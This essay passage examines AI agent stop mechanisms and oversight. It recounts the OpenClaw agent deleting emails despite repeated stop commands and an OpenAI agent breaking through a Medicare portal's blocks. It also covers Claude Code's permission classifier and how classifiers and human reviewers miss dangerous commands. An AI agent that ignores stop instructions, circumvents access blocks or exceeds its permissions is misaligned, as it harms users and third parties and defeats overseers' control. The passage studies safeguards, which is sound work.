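At 50 outages a day, the stops cost $1,000 a day. The company would then do well to improve the link or run the machine more slowly so that it can tolerate longer outages.

This calculation leaves out any harm from the stop itself. If a stopped machine can cause an accident, as when other vehicles hit stranded robotaxis in Wuhan, that risk should be counted against stopping. An aircraft can't use this kind of stop. Stopping can also cause problems in software. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Programmers can reduce this risk by grouping related changes so that an interrupted group has no effect.

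Workers who lose an hour a day to needless stops may tape down a safety switch. A slightly less sensitive stop that stays in use can therefore protect people better than one they disable.

### The OpenClaw incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an AI agent had begun deleting her emails and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and controlling it through a messaging app. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her post on his blog and described its screenshot (Willison 2026).

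The screenshot shows the agent reporting commands as it runs them, including one that it labels a "nuclear option" for trashing old messages. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asks what is going on. She writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, tells the agent to stop at 6:02 and writes "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent keeps running commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a second screenshot, in which Yue tells the agent that it stopped only when she ended all the processes on the computer. The agent replies that it violated her instruction. The reply doesn't establish what happened inside the system, because a language model can produce a plausible apology without any record of the cause.

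The screenshots support the claim that typed stop messages didn't halt the agent, but they don't establish why. Yue says she had told the agent to suggest deletions and not act until she told it to, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she says, was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more text. She believes the summary left out her instruction.

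Her explanation is plausible, but no known published investigation confirms it, and Yue herself had doubts. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Two public databases list the incident, but neither adds independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report and describes an attempt to delete emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, in text the OECD labels as AI-generated.

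Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have held them in a queue until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Both would look the same on Yue's phone, but OpenClaw's logs might show which happened.

The three minutes in the screenshot were long enough for Yue to notice the problem and object several times, but her commands did not stop the agent. She then used an out-of-band stop by running to the computer and ending the processes, which was possible only because the computer was nearby. If the agent moved the messages to a trash folder, as its comments suggest, she may still have been able to restore them.

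### Enforcing approval outside the model

For a language model, an instruction such as "don't act until I tell you" or "stop" is text that influences its next output. The instruction can drop out of the conversation, conflict with another one or have too little influence. A rule that the surrounding software enforces is more reliable. For example, a model that manages a mailbox can be limited to proposing deletions, while a separate program holds the password and deletes messages only after the user presses "approve". The messages then stay in the mailbox until the user approves, even if the model fails to follow the instruction.

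The program has to block every route to the mailbox. Requiring approval for the "delete" command achieves little if the agent is allowed to run any script it writes, because a script can delete files too.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission check for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It works as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
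2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier, which is a second language model, examines everything else before it happens. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions. The software hides the agent's own explanations from it, so the agent can't talk it into agreeing.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

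The classifier is a separate model, and like any model it is less predictable than a fixed rule. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

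**Approvals for one exact action** avoid this guesswork. Suppose Yue's agent had proposed deleting twelve messages. The software could show her the list and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the list changes. Her approval would apply only to that fingerprint, work once, and expire after a few minutes. If the agent then added a thirteenth message, the fingerprint would no longer match and the software would refuse the deletion. For a script, the fingerprint has to cover the contents as well as the name, or the agent could change the script after the user approved it.

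**Permissions that lapse** limit what an agent can do when the user can no longer reach it. The user might grant access to the mailbox for one minute at a time, and the mail program would refuse further deletions unless the user renewed the permission. If the agent deletes two messages a second and the user's phone loses its connection just after a renewal, the agent can delete at most 120 more. A ten-minute permission would allow 1,200. Shorter permissions interrupt the work more often, but having a program renew them automatically would remove the protection, because the program would keep renewing them even if the user had left.

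A user who presses "stop" also needs confirmation that the stop took effect. An unreliable link can't guarantee acknowledgement, but the software can still distinguish between receiving the command and carrying it out. The agent's own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence, because it may have started background jobs or other agents that continue without it. Evidence from outside the agent is better, such as a list showing no running processes and a mail server reporting no further deletions. The software can also withdraw the agent's passwords, so that any process the software missed can do little.

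### How often people approve and interrupt

These safeguards still depend on how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, which would move users from in the loop to on the loop.

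The data only partly support this interpretation. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or excessive (17 per cent). Many interruptions were therefore ordinary teamwork rather than vetoes of dangerous actions. The figures also come from one company's users, and Claude itself assigned the reasons.

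By August, Anthropic had made the automatic check the default for many customers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a sign of carelessness, and a better test is whether users notice the dangerous ones.

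For this purpose the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks, without revealing what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals allow a direct comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
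|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, and 110 of these would still have got through if the testers had also checked every command. The testers rejected about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. They also became less attentive during a session, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

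Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Even so, extra care would have to be very effective to eliminate such a large difference.

Reviewers of finished code may become less attentive too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents submitted to public projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved and their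 code merited more approvals.

One remedy is to ask fewer and more important questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some probably disliked the approach and didn't fear harm, but they evidently read the plans. In Anthropic's February data, Claude judged that only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If software requested approval only for these, a user would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions and could give each one more thought. The software would have to identify irreversible actions correctly, because nobody would check the rest beforehand.

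### The Medicare breach

Humans can't veto an action they don't know about. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to obtain data from another government institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The government said the portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

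Documents the government later tabled in parliament show how long the information took to reach the people responsible. The dates come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, Australian Computer Society, 2026) and from Jose and Thomas.

| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
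| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The email probably took seconds to arrive, but OpenAI had sent it to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. Long before that, the government's systems had failed to detect the break-in. OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, then took about four more weeks to report it. The company may have needed some of that time to verify what had happened, but it could have sent a preliminary warning.

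By August it was far too late for anyone to veto the break-in, but an earlier report could still have limited further damage. The agent had found a way to make the server run commands without a password, and anyone else who discovered this weakness could have used it until the agency fixed it. A company that runs such agents needs an alert that reaches a person while the agent is still active. It also needs an emergency contact at the organisations its agents might affect, and should telephone if nobody acknowledges a message.

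### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias may have contributed to the testers' many approvals.

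The safe-state requirement is useful because it rules out a stop that creates a new danger. But the article sets no time limit and doesn't explicitly require the stop to work independently of the software it interrupts. A company might argue that typing "stop" into a chat is a "similar procedure". The OpenClaw incident suggests that regulators should ask for a test of whether the stop still works when the model ignores the message.

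Article 14 also does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as Patriot, because the Act excludes them. Cars and civil aircraft fall under separate EU safety laws, and lawmakers need only take Article 14 into account when they write new rules under those laws. Article 14 covers an email agent only if the agent serves one of the Act's high-risk purposes, such as sorting job applications.

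The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
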